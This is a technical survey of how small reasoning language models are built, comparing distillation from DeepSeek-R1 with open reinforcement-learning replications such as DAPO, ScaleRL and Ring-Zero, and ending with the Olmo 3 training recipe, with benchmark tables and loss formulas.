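The distilled model and the RL-trained model started from the same base model, so prior knowledge cannot explain the difference of almost 26 points on AIME. A developer who already has R1 can get a better 32B model by copying its solutions than by using DeepSeek's RL recipe, and with less computation. DeepSeek concluded that RL on smaller models needs enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distillation.

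This leaves out the cost of first training the teacher, R1, with RL on a base model twenty times as large. None of DeepSeek's six students matched R1 on any test in the comparison. DeepSeek added that progress beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more RL.

The 47.0% also comes from a single RL recipe, and a better one might have produced a higher score. DeepSeek kept the maximum response length at 32,768 tokens throughout this run, whereas R1-Zero's accuracy had jumped when DeepSeek doubled that limit. DeepSeek also did not test RL on a student model already trained on R1's outputs. It expected this to improve the distilled models substantially but left it to other researchers.

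### The open replications

The first open datasets, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos, were small, with about 17,000 examples each. The NovaSky team released Sky-T1 in January 2025, shortly before R1 came out, and advertised a training cost of under $450. Its teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the developers of Qwen. Bespoke Labs produced Bespoke-Stratos within days of R1's release, using R1 as the teacher. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sky-T1's 32B model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 and Bespoke's 63.3%. Their teachers scored 50.0% and 79.8% respectively, so the stronger teacher had the stronger student in this case.

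Hugging Face's Open-R1 project worked on a larger scale. Its OpenR1-Math-220k dataset contains R1's solutions to about 220,000 mathematics problems, and its Mixture-of-Thoughts dataset has 350,000 examples from mathematics, code and science. OpenThoughts, a collaboration of universities and companies, used 600,000 checked solutions from OpenR1-Math in its second dataset, OpenThoughts2-1M. According to *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), the 32B model trained on that dataset was the first built on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's distilled 32B model on standard tests.

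The results for 7B models show how much larger datasets helped. All scores in this table come from Guha and colleagues.

| 7B model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any copying | – | – | 15.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | R1 | 17,000 | 14.3 |
| OpenThinker | R1 | 114,000 | 29.3 |
| OpenR1-Distill (Mixture-of-Thoughts) | R1 | 350,000 | 57.7 |
| OpenThinker2 | R1 | 1 million | 60.7 |
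| OpenThinker3 | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | R1 | 800,000 | 51.3 |

The rows differ in more than the amount of data. The datasets use different questions, and DeepSeek's and Hugging Face's models both started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Even so, public data was clearly good enough by mid-2025 to reproduce DeepSeek's 7B result on AIME and then exceed it.

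The size of OpenThinker3's lead is less certain. Guha and colleagues reported a lead of 20.5 points over DeepSeek's 7B model on GPQA Diamond. They measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2%, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Using DeepSeek's figure, the lead is less than 5 points. The same model can score very differently in two laboratories, so small differences between replications are hard to trust.

### Which choices in the data matter

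Most replications changed several things at once, but Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments changing one step of the recipe at a time. For each version, they produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They didn't use four other tests until they had finished choosing the recipe.

The source of the questions had a large effect. Among 27 sources of programming questions, the best gave an average score 17.2 points above the worst. Questions written by people had no consistent advantage over questions written by models. In mathematics, the best source of each kind scored almost the same, 58.5% and 58.8%. Combining more sources did not help either. Drawing programming questions from the two best sources gave an average of 41.3%, compared with 36.4% for the sixteen best. Selecting harder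 questions did help, by about 4 to 6 points over random selection. The researchers did this by asking a model to rate each question's difficulty, or by keeping the questions to which a model wrote the longest responses.

Sampling several solutions to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions. In one test with 31,600 science examples, training on 16 solutions to each of about 2,000 questions gave an average score of 36.2%, compared with 35.0% for one solution per question. This is useful because good questions are scarce, while a teacher model can generate any number of solutions.

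A developer cannot choose a teacher by its test scores alone. The least expected result was that students learned more from QwQ-32B, the finished successor to Sky-T1's teacher, than from R1. R1 had scored higher than QwQ-32B on several tests, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But students trained on QwQ-32B's traces for mathematics questions averaged 71.6% on the mathematics tests, compared with 64.8% for those trained on R1's. Yu and colleagues describe a possible explanation from Li and colleagues (2026), who found that traces that proceed directly towards an answer can teach better than traces that branch into many alternatives.

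### Are 1,000 examples enough?

Two projects from early 2025 seem to contradict the table of 7B models. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model, s1, on exactly 1,000 examples. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 817 in *LIMO*. Both projects started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and reported about 57% on AIME 2024.

For s1, the researchers gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a trace for each. They removed badly formatted questions and then those that a 7B or 32B Qwen model could solve, which left 24,496. From these they drew examples across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. It raised the score on AIME from 26.7% to 50.0% (seven more problems) and on MATH-500 from 84.0% to 92.6%.

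The remaining gain came from budget forcing, which requires no further training. When the model is about to end its chain of thought, a program blocks the ending and inserts "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes corrects itself. The program can also cut the chain off at a chosen length. With budget forcing, the model solved two more AIME problems, raising its score to 56.7%. The benefit levelled off after about six insertions, and blocking the ending too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop.

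Ye and colleagues argue that such small datasets work because the base model already has the necessary knowledge. They estimate that Llama 3 was pre-trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning, about twice Llama 2's total for all subjects. They think a few well-chosen examples only show the model how to use this knowledge in extended reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their s1 result. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats that explanation based on the same result, so it adds no independent support.

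The strength of the starting model seems to matter a great deal. A 32B model trained on Bespoke's 17,000 examples scored 63.3% on AIME, but the 7B model trained on them scored 14.3%, no better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without that training. On LiveCodeBench, the 7B model scored 27.4%, almost 9 points below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues cite several other studies in which weak models struggled to learn from long traces. Some developers respond by mixing in shorter solutions, or by first training a medium-sized model to act as the teacher.

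These results fit the idea that SFT brings out existing ability, but they do not rule out that it also adds new ability. A 32B model may learn faster from each example. Some studies in the same survey found that SFT increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts, which suggests that student models can gain some abilities they lacked before.

The tests of s1 are also too small to show that more data doesn't help. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on the thirty AIME problems, one problem more than training on the 1,000 selected examples. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better with the full set, so the full set could still be substantially better. The evidence for careful selection comes mainly from the same thirty problems. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave 36.7% on AIME, four problems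 fewer than the selected set. On MATH-500 the difference was smaller, with 90.6% for the random set and 93.0% for the selected one.

The figure of 1,000 examples also doesn't include the work of choosing them. Muennighoff and colleagues generated 59,000 traces and discarded most of them. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems and used R1, among other models, to find those that even strong models often failed. They compare their model's 57.1% on AIME with the 6.5% scored by an earlier model trained by SFT on a far larger dataset. Both groups started from the same model, which Muennighoff and colleagues found scored 26.7%, so the improvement over that model is about 30 points.

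A thousand good examples can therefore turn a strong 32B model into a competent reasoning model. No project here matched the 72.6% scored by DeepSeek's 32B model with so few examples, and Muennighoff and colleagues called it an open question whether that is possible. Guha and colleagues found that a 7B model's accuracy kept rising as they increased the data from 316 examples to 31,600, and their best model used 1.2 million.

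### Does a trace have to be correct?

DeepSeek discarded every trace with a wrong answer, and the standard recipe does the same. The s1 results suggest that this filtering matters less than one would expect. Muennighoff and colleagues kept wrong solutions in the s1 training set because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning, and their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces correct.

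Guha and colleagues tested whether it helps to filter a teacher's solutions for correctness before training a student on them. They generated 63,200 solutions to mathematics questions and compared different ways of choosing half of them. The student averaged 64.8% on the mathematics tests when trained on a random half, and 61.4% when a GPT model selected correct solutions. No filtering method clearly beat training on everything in mathematics, code or science, so they dropped the step. One possible reason is that a teacher makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, so filtering for correctness removes the questions from which the student would have learned most.

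Other researchers have damaged traces on purpose. Yu and colleagues summarise an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), who found that disrupting the structure of a chain of thought hurt the student more than corrupting its content. In the 17 × 24 calculation, putting the steps in the wrong order would disrupt the structure, and changing some of the numbers would corrupt the content. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. Ten faulty examples can hardly teach much mathematics, but they can show a model that it should write at length and check its work before answering, and a capable base model may need little more than that.

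Mistakes can even be useful if the trace later corrects them. Wei and Kim (2026) and Wen and colleagues (2026), also in the survey, found that students trained only on the shortest correct solutions did not learn to backtrack. Such solutions contain no mistakes, so they don't show the student how to recover from one.

The quality of the steps still matters. A trace with a wrong final answer may be correct for thousands of tokens before one mistake, so "incorrect" traces can still contain a lot of correct reasoning. Do and colleagues (2025) improved results by selecting traces whose steps were relevant and followed from one another, which checking the final answer cannot detect. Yu and colleagues also warn that many findings in this field are correlations. Longer traces, for example, usually come with harder problems and a different structure, and few experiments have separated these effects.

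### Did R1 itself learn by copying?

The success of distillation strengthened the suspicion that R1 had itself learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. If a few thousand traces can transform a strong base model, a modest amount of copied text could have contributed substantially to R1. DeepSeek denied this to its peer reviewers. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication" in a *Nature* news article republished by *Scientific American*.

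DeepSeek disclosed more about the base model. Guo and colleagues state that some web pages in its training data contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. They deny deliberately adding synthetic text from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training.

The web pages in the base model's training data could have included worked solutions from earlier models such as GPT-4, but not long traces from o1. DeepSeek gives the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and OpenAI then hid o1's raw chains of thought from users. DeepSeek's reply to the referees covered the reasoning examples but not the roughly 200,000 general ones, and outsiders cannot inspect either set.

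Other groups' success with distillation doesn't help resolve the dispute over where R1's ability came from, because R1's traces would be just as useful to a student whatever the source of that ability. Sky-T1, s1 and the OpenThoughts models all learned from the outputs of an existing reasoning model. The relevant evidence has to come from groups that apply RL to a base model without giving it any teacher's solutions.

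## Can the reinforcement learning be reproduced in the open?

Other groups have reproduced the RL behind R1-Zero on smaller models and published the code and data needed to repeat it. By the end of March 2025, two teams had applied RL to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in DeepSeek's 32B experiment, and slightly exceeded DeepSeek's 47.0% on AIME 2024. Neither team gave the model solutions from a teacher model. One of the teams got only 30% using GRPO as DeepSeek first described it, and researchers have since proposed many changes to the algorithm. Later comparisons suggest that only a few of these changes make a large difference.

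### The first replications

TinyZero was the cheapest of the early attempts, with a training run that cost less than $30. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in January 2025 after training a Qwen2.5 base model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 25 and a target of 40, for example, 3 × 5 + 25 earns the reward. The model learned to try combinations, check them and try again. Countdown is far easier than AIME, so TinyZero showed only that the basic loop of sampling, checking and reinforcing works on a small model.

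In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied one recipe to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama and Mistral models as well as Qwen. They trained the models with GRPO on about 8,000 problems from two public collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with no reward for format. Each model's average score across six mathematics tests improved. Llama-3.1-8B went from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K and from 13.6% to 23.0% on MATH-500.

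Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, worked on a larger scale, with 129,000 problems in mathematics and general reasoning. They used PPO, the older algorithm with a second network that predicts the final reward, and set its two discounting parameters to 1. The advantage of each token then reduces to

Aₜ = R − V(sₜ),

where R is the final reward and V(sₜ) is the second network's prediction from the text so far. If the network predicts 0.25 partway through a solution that turns out to be correct, the next token gets an advantage of +0.75. When Hu and colleagues set one of the parameters to 0.95, training became slower and less stable. At that setting, the influence of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token further back, so almost none of it reaches the start of a long chain of thought.

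Hu and colleagues' 32B model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 and also beat DeepSeek's 32B RL model by about half a point on both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. They stress that they needed only a tenth as many training steps, but each step used 8,192 responses, compared with DeepSeek's 512. Over 1,200 steps, their model generated about 9.8 million responses, roughly twice as many as DeepSeek's.

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University got the highest score and used the fewest problems relative to that score. *DAPO* (2025) describes a modified version of GRPO that brought Qwen2.5-32B to 50% on AIME 2024, using 17,000 mathematics problems. To let a program check answers without mistakes, the team had a language model rewrite questions to have whole-number answers. For example, if the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. The run took half as many training steps as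 DeepSeek's, with the same number of responses per step, not counting responses that the method discards.

All the AIME scores below are averages over repeated attempts. A dash marks a number that the developers did not give.

| Base model | Trained by | Problems | AIME 2024 before RL (%) | AIME 2024 after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zeng and colleagues | 8,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Zeng and colleagues | 8,000 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
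| Qwen2.5-7B | Zeng and colleagues | 8,000 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hu and colleagues | 129,000 | – | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zeng and colleagues | 8,000 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Zeng and colleagues | 8,000 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Zeng and colleagues | 8,000 | 4.5 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hu and colleagues | 129,000 | – | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | *DAPO* | 17,000 | near 0 | 50 |
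| Qwen2.5-32B | Guo and colleagues | – | – | 47.0 |

The last three scores differ by at most one problem out of thirty, so they are best read as a tie. The bigger effort by Hu and colleagues beat the simple recipe by about 2 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 21 on Qwen2.5-32B. This suggests that a larger model has more to gain from long training, although the two recipes differ in many ways. The number of training problems does not explain the ranking, because the DAPO run used far fewer than Hu and colleagues did.

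In DeepScaleR, another Berkeley project from early 2025, Michael Luo and colleagues applied RL to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which had already learned by copying a larger model. They trained it on about 40,000 mathematics problems, using about 3,800 hours of Nvidia A100 time. Its AIME 2024 score rose from about 29% to 43.1%, which confirmed DeepSeek's expectation that RL would substantially improve its distilled models. In the project's title, Luo and colleagues claim to beat o1-preview, but OpenAI reported a higher score for that model, 44.6%.

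### Why did DeepSeek's early small models fail?

DeepSeek's own results with smaller models were mixed. Its early RL runs on a 7B and a 16B model produced no meaningful gains on AIME, but a later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, in line with the open replications. Guo and colleagues report that the trained model scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The base model came out before o1 and six months before the AIME 2025 exam, so it cannot have memorised its answers.

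The most likely explanation is that the base models had learned different amounts of mathematics. Zeng and colleagues provide the best evidence because they used the same training settings for every model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training on mathematical text, reached 24.0% on AIME, and the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B reached 15.6%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 0.2% despite being slightly larger than either, so size alone does not decide whether RL works.

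AIME is also a poor measure of progress in a weak model. DeepSeek-Math-7B gained almost nothing on AIME in the same experiments, but its score on MATH-500 doubled from 19.4% to 39.6%. If DeepSeek had tested its early models on easier problems, it might have found gains too.

Problem difficulty affects training as well as testing. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, only about 3% of groups of sixteen responses contain a success to reinforce. Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training two 7B models on easy, medium and hard sets of about 8,000 problems each. Mistral-7B did worse as the training problems got harder. On the hardest set, its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern and did worst when trained on the easy set, where it had little left to learn.

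The repetition that DeepSeek saw in its early models also appeared in Mistral-7B, whose longer responses contained gibberish in several languages. Growing response length, which DeepSeek presented as a sign of deeper thinking in R1-Zero, can therefore also be a sign of failure. To tell the two apart, Zeng and colleagues tracked the share of responses that hit the length limit, which was under 5% in most of their healthy runs.

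Rewards for format can also hurt a weak model. When Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any response that did not put its answer in a prescribed box, Llama-3.1-8B learned the format but never learned to answer correctly. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the format from the start, got worse later in the run. Hu and colleagues gave no separate reward for format and found that their base models learned it quickly anyway, because the checking program could only find and reward an answer in the right place.

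DeepSeek did not name its early 7B and 16B models or publish their scores, so outsiders cannot confirm which of these causes applied. The replications do rule out a general failure of RL in small models, since RL raised even Qwen2.5-0.5B's MATH-500 score from 15.8% to 34.4%.

The replications also bear on whether RL needs a base model already trained on the output of reasoning models. Qwen2.5 is not an ideal test because its developers used a lot of model-written text in pre-training, its base models already check their answers before RL, and some Qwen models have improved even with random rewards. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, all released before o1, improved at mathematics with RL. In the Llama and DeepSeek models, responses that verify a result or enumerate cases became three to four times as common. So RL can strengthen these behaviours without any text from a reasoning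 model, although the models that started with more of them ended up far better at AIME.

### Repairing GRPO

The plain GRPO run described in *DAPO* reached 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's result with the same base model. The team concluded that DeepSeek had probably left out important details, and made five changes that together added 20 points. To see what they do, it helps to write GRPO out token by token, as most implementations compute it:

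J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) ].

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρᵢₜ is the current probability of its t-th token divided by the probability when the model generated it. The penalty for drifting away from a reference model is missing because the DAPO team removed it. They argued that a reasoning model has to move far from its base model anyway. The DAPO version is

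J = E[ (1/Σᵢ|oᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)Aᵢ) ],

and it uses only questions for which

0 < number of correct responses < G.

**Questions without a signal.** The last condition excludes groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong, because the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves. With sixteen responses per group, a question that the model solves 95% of the time produces an all-correct group 44% of the time, and at 99% this rises to 85%. Each batch then contains fewer useful questions, and the updates become noisier. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups without a signal and draws new questions until the batch is full. This requires more responses, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also points out. The DAPO team reports that the extra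 responses need not slow training, because the longest responses usually determine how long a batch takes, and that the model reached a given accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling. It was the last change added and raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single step.

In the plain GRPO run, the responses to a question soon became nearly identical, so the model stopped finding new approaches. The DAPO team traced this partly to the upper clipping limit. With ε at 0.2, a correct response can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012 before the limit stops it. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit has no effect on common tokens. GRPO therefore restrains rare tokens that might begin a new line of reasoning and lets common ones become more dominant.

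DAPO separates the two limits and raises only the upper one, to 0.28, so the rare token can now reach 0.0128 in one batch. The difference compounds over batches. A token that rises to the limit each time grows about sixfold over ten batches under the old limit and almost twelvefold under the new one. The lower limit stays at 0.2, because loosening it would let training push the probability of some tokens so close to zero that the model would never sample them again. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had set ε to 10 for R1's first RL stage, which is much looser than DAPO's upper limit. This may be one of the missing details behind the failed GRPO run.

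GRPO has a length bias because it divides each response's contribution by its own length, 1/|oᵢ|. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 8,000, each token in the longer response is discouraged only an eighth as much. This makes the penalty for long wrong responses too weak, and the DAPO paper reports that length grew through gibberish and repetition. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts the same. This added only 1 point on AIME but made training more stable.

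**Difficulty bias.** Dr. GRPO, the variant that Liu and colleagues proposed, also removes the division by response length. In addition, it drops the standard deviation from the advantage, which leaves

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G).

If four of sixteen responses to 17 × 24 are correct, each correct one now gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under standard GRPO. In an evenly split group, the new values are +0.5 and −0.5. Questions that the model gets mostly right or mostly wrong therefore lose the extra weight that GRPO gives them.

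**Truncated responses.** Developers have to set a maximum length, and a response that reaches it gets cut off before the answer. Treating it as wrong punishes reasoning that may have been sound. The DAPO team first left truncated responses out of the update, which raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%. They then added a gradual penalty to the reward. With a maximum L_max of 20,480 tokens and a penalty zone L_zone covering the last 4,096, it is

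R_length = (L_max − L_zone − |o|)/L_zone

for a response that ends inside the zone. Shorter responses have no penalty, and those over the maximum get −1. A response of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, loses 0.5. This raised the score from 38% to 41%.

These gains show only roughly how much each change helped. The team added the changes in one order, so each gain depends on the changes already in place, and several gains amount to less than one AIME problem.

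Starting with a low limit on response length and raising it in stages saves compute early in training, because a base model writes short responses anyway and its very long ones are mostly repetition. DeepScaleR began at 8,000 tokens and raised the limit to 16,000 and then 24,000. DeepSeek similarly doubled R1-Zero's limit late in training. In the formula, the schedule changes only the length at which a response is cut off.

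### Which changes matter at scale

Most of these repairs come from one or two runs on one model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared them under the same conditions, spending more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They mainly trained an 8B model on about 53,000 mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on 1,000 more from the same collection. For each recipe, they fitted a curve of accuracy R against computation C:

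R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting accuracy, and R_max is the ceiling the recipe approaches with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, a run that uses three times C_mid achieves 90% of the possible gain. The curve shows separately how fast a recipe learns and how high its accuracy can go, which a comparison at a single point can confuse. Small batches, for instance, looked better early in training but led to a lower ceiling.

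Numerical precision was one of two choices that raised the ceiling a great deal in the initial comparisons. Developers usually generate responses with one program and compute updates with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so the ratio ρ deviates from 1 even when the model has not changed. Computing the network's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

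The other was the way of limiting updates. Under GRPO and DAPO, a token in a correct response stops contributing once its ratio has passed the upper limit. A method named CISPO, from the company MiniMax, keeps every token and caps only its weight:

J = E[ (1/Σᵢ|oᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ sg(min(ρᵢₜ, ε_max)) Aᵢ log π_θ(oᵢₜ | q, oᵢ,₍<ₜ₎) ],

where sg means that the algorithm treats the capped ratio as a fixed number when it computes the update. If "wait" is rare and helps, CISPO goes on making it more likely. CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's loss. So did GSPO, a method from Qwen's developers that computes one ratio for a whole response.

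Khatri and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO's change to the advantage made little difference. Performance was similar whether they divided the advantage by the standard deviation within each group, by the standard deviation across the whole batch, or not at all. Dropping questions that gave no signal worked better than counting them in the batch, and it takes less compute than DAPO's resampling. Permanently removing questions that the model already solved at least 90% of the time helped further.

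Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe, ScaleRL, and then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached about the same ceiling. Even going back to DAPO's loss mainly made learning less efficient, with B falling from 2.01 to 1.77. Many of the fixes evidently overlap, so a recipe with sufficient precision and a few other safeguards can do without any one of them. The researchers kept them all because a safeguard that seems redundant in one model can matter in another. The precision fix, for example, made little difference to the 8B model in these final tests but helped a larger one.

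Longer responses and larger models more dependably raised the highest accuracy that training could reach. A response limit of about 32,000 tokens slowed early learning compared with 14,000 but gave a better final result. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the RL computation. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted accuracy at 100,000. That run used about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, on newer and faster chips. Most of the authors did the work at Meta, so open research at this scale still depends on a company's hardware.

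### Are simple recipes enough?

Hu and colleagues had already used plain PPO to argue for simplicity. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) supports them. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, it found that a minimal combination of techniques beat both GRPO and DAPO on small Qwen3 models. The largest test so far is *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026), which applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them used for each token. After the first RL stage, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. A related model with 104 billion parameters reached 71.2%. The trillion-parameter base model is newer as well as larger than DeepSeek's, so size alone does not explain the improvement over R1-Zero.

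Tang and colleagues describe their changes as few and simple, but the run depended on them. They tested the main ones on the 104B model. When they computed ρ the usual way, small differences between the program that generates the responses and the one that computes the updates grew until training collapsed within about 800 steps. Training stayed stable when they took the numerator of ρ from the update program and the denominator from the generation program. They also raised the length limit in stages, from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

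Tang and colleagues' results conflict with earlier ones in two places. Their training crashed without a penalty for drifting from a reference model, whereas Hu and colleagues got their best results without one, and the DAPO team and Khatri and colleagues also left it out. Part of the reason is probably their loss, a variant of CISPO, which strongly amplifies rare tokens and any numerical errors in them. Among the algorithms Tang and colleagues compared, CISPO learned fastest and was the least stable, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. The loss cannot be the whole explanation, because Khatri and colleagues used CISPO without the penalty and their training stayed stable. Tang and colleagues also dropped the penalty after the first stage, so they needed it mainly to get reasoning started.

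The other conflict is over response length. The DAPO team weighted every token equally to stop responses from growing through gibberish. Tang and colleagues did the same to encourage longer responses, but later had to return to weighting each response equally because length was growing out of control. Equal token weighting could plausibly have both effects, because it penalizes long failures more and rewards long successes more. A weak model early in training may produce too many long failures, while a stronger one later produces mostly successes, so the best weighting may change during a run.

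The ceiling itself is also less certain than a fitted curve suggests. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps and fitted both the curve above and a simpler one without a ceiling,

R(C) = R₀ + B log(C/C_ref),

where C_ref is a reference amount of computation. The two were almost indistinguishable over those 200 steps. When Cheng and colleagues continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computation, a run on mathematics alone followed the line without a ceiling more closely, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off. They also showed mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited range. A short run therefore cannot establish where the ceiling lies, or whether the model is anywhere near it. The forecasts were accurate for mathematics, which both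 runs had trained on, and much less reliable for coding and planning tasks.

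## How are small reasoning models built now?

Developers of small reasoning models now usually combine copying with RL, and many add two steps. One is extra pretraining on text that includes worked reasoning, before any fine-tuning. The other is on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates the responses and a stronger teacher scores each token. With on-policy distillation, passing a large model's abilities on to a small one takes much less compute than before. Developers also use it to merge several specialised models into one.

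Qwen3 and Olmo 3, two model families from 2025, show how much recipes differ. Qwen3, described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), succeeds the Qwen2.5 models that most early replications used. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built Olmo 3 with university partners.

| | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen's own, 235 billion parameters | Qwen's own, 8 billion | Olmo's own, 32 billion |
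| Extra pretraining on reasoning text | Data not published | Data not published | Part of a final mix of 100 billion tokens |
| SFT data | A small set of checked solutions, later also direct answers | Output of larger Qwen3 models | 2.25 million examples, then 200,000 preference pairs |
| RL domains | 3,995 checkable problems from many fields, then general tasks | None | Mathematics, code, instructions, chat |
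| RL algorithm | GRPO | On-policy distillation instead | GRPO with several repairs |
| Reported cost | No total published | A tenth of the GPU-hours of the large model's four-stage method | $2.75 million with pretraining, before a last RL run |
| Released | Weights | Weights | Weights, data, code, intermediate versions, logs |

Developers disagree about how much SFT should come before RL. The Qwen team kept the first round of SFT on its largest model as small as possible, to leave the model room to improve during RL. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe that starts from the base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base, treats SFT as the stage that builds most abilities and RL as refinement. The strength of the base model may explain part of the disagreement. A large model can find many correct solutions by itself, and RL can reinforce those. The Qwen team did not expect the same of its small models, so it trained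 them with a teacher model.

### One recipe from start to finish

Olmo 3's recipe is the best one to follow in detail because its developers published the data and the model at every stage. They first trained the 32B base model on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. After this stage, the model averaged 48.4% on a set of mathematics tests for base models.

The next stage, often called midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including ordinary worked problems, instructions with responses, and long chains of thought. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write some of the chains for tasks that call for a particular skill, such as finding the bug in a program or working backwards from an answer to its problem. The mathematics average rose to 69.7%, then fell to 61.4% when the team trained the model to handle longer texts, as a reasoning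 model must.

Most of the midtraining text was not reasoning, so the increase cannot all be credited to the chains of thought. In one trial, leaving out both the chains and the instruction data lowered the mathematics average from 48.7% to 43.1% and slightly lowered scores on every other group of tests. However, a mix weighted heavily towards mathematics, code and reasoning did worse on general questions, so the team settled on a compromise.

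Midtraining also makes experiments with RL on base models harder to interpret, because a base model may already have seen thousands of long chains of thought, and outsiders usually cannot check. The Olmo team therefore released a separate set of 7B models trained with RL directly from the base model, on problems it had checked for overlap with the earlier training data.

The reasoning model itself went through three kinds of training after that. These are its scores, in percent, from *Olmo 3*.

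| After | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | ZebraLogic | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.2 | 75.8 | 55.7 | 70.5 | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| Preference training | 70.7 | 81.9 | 57.6 | 74.5 | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| RL, 750 steps | 72.5 | 83.5 | 58.1 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| RL, 2,300 steps | 78.1 | 83.3 | 56.7 | 80.1 | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, IFBench tests checkable instructions much as IFEval does, and in AlpacaEval a language model judges chat responses.

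**Supervised fine-tuning.** A third of the 2.25 million examples are mathematics solutions from OpenThoughts3, which Guha and colleagues built with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The rest cover code, science, instructions, chat and safety, with R1 as the teacher for many of the conversations. After this stage, the model already scored 10 points higher on AIME 2025 than DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, which scored 56.3% in the same evaluation.

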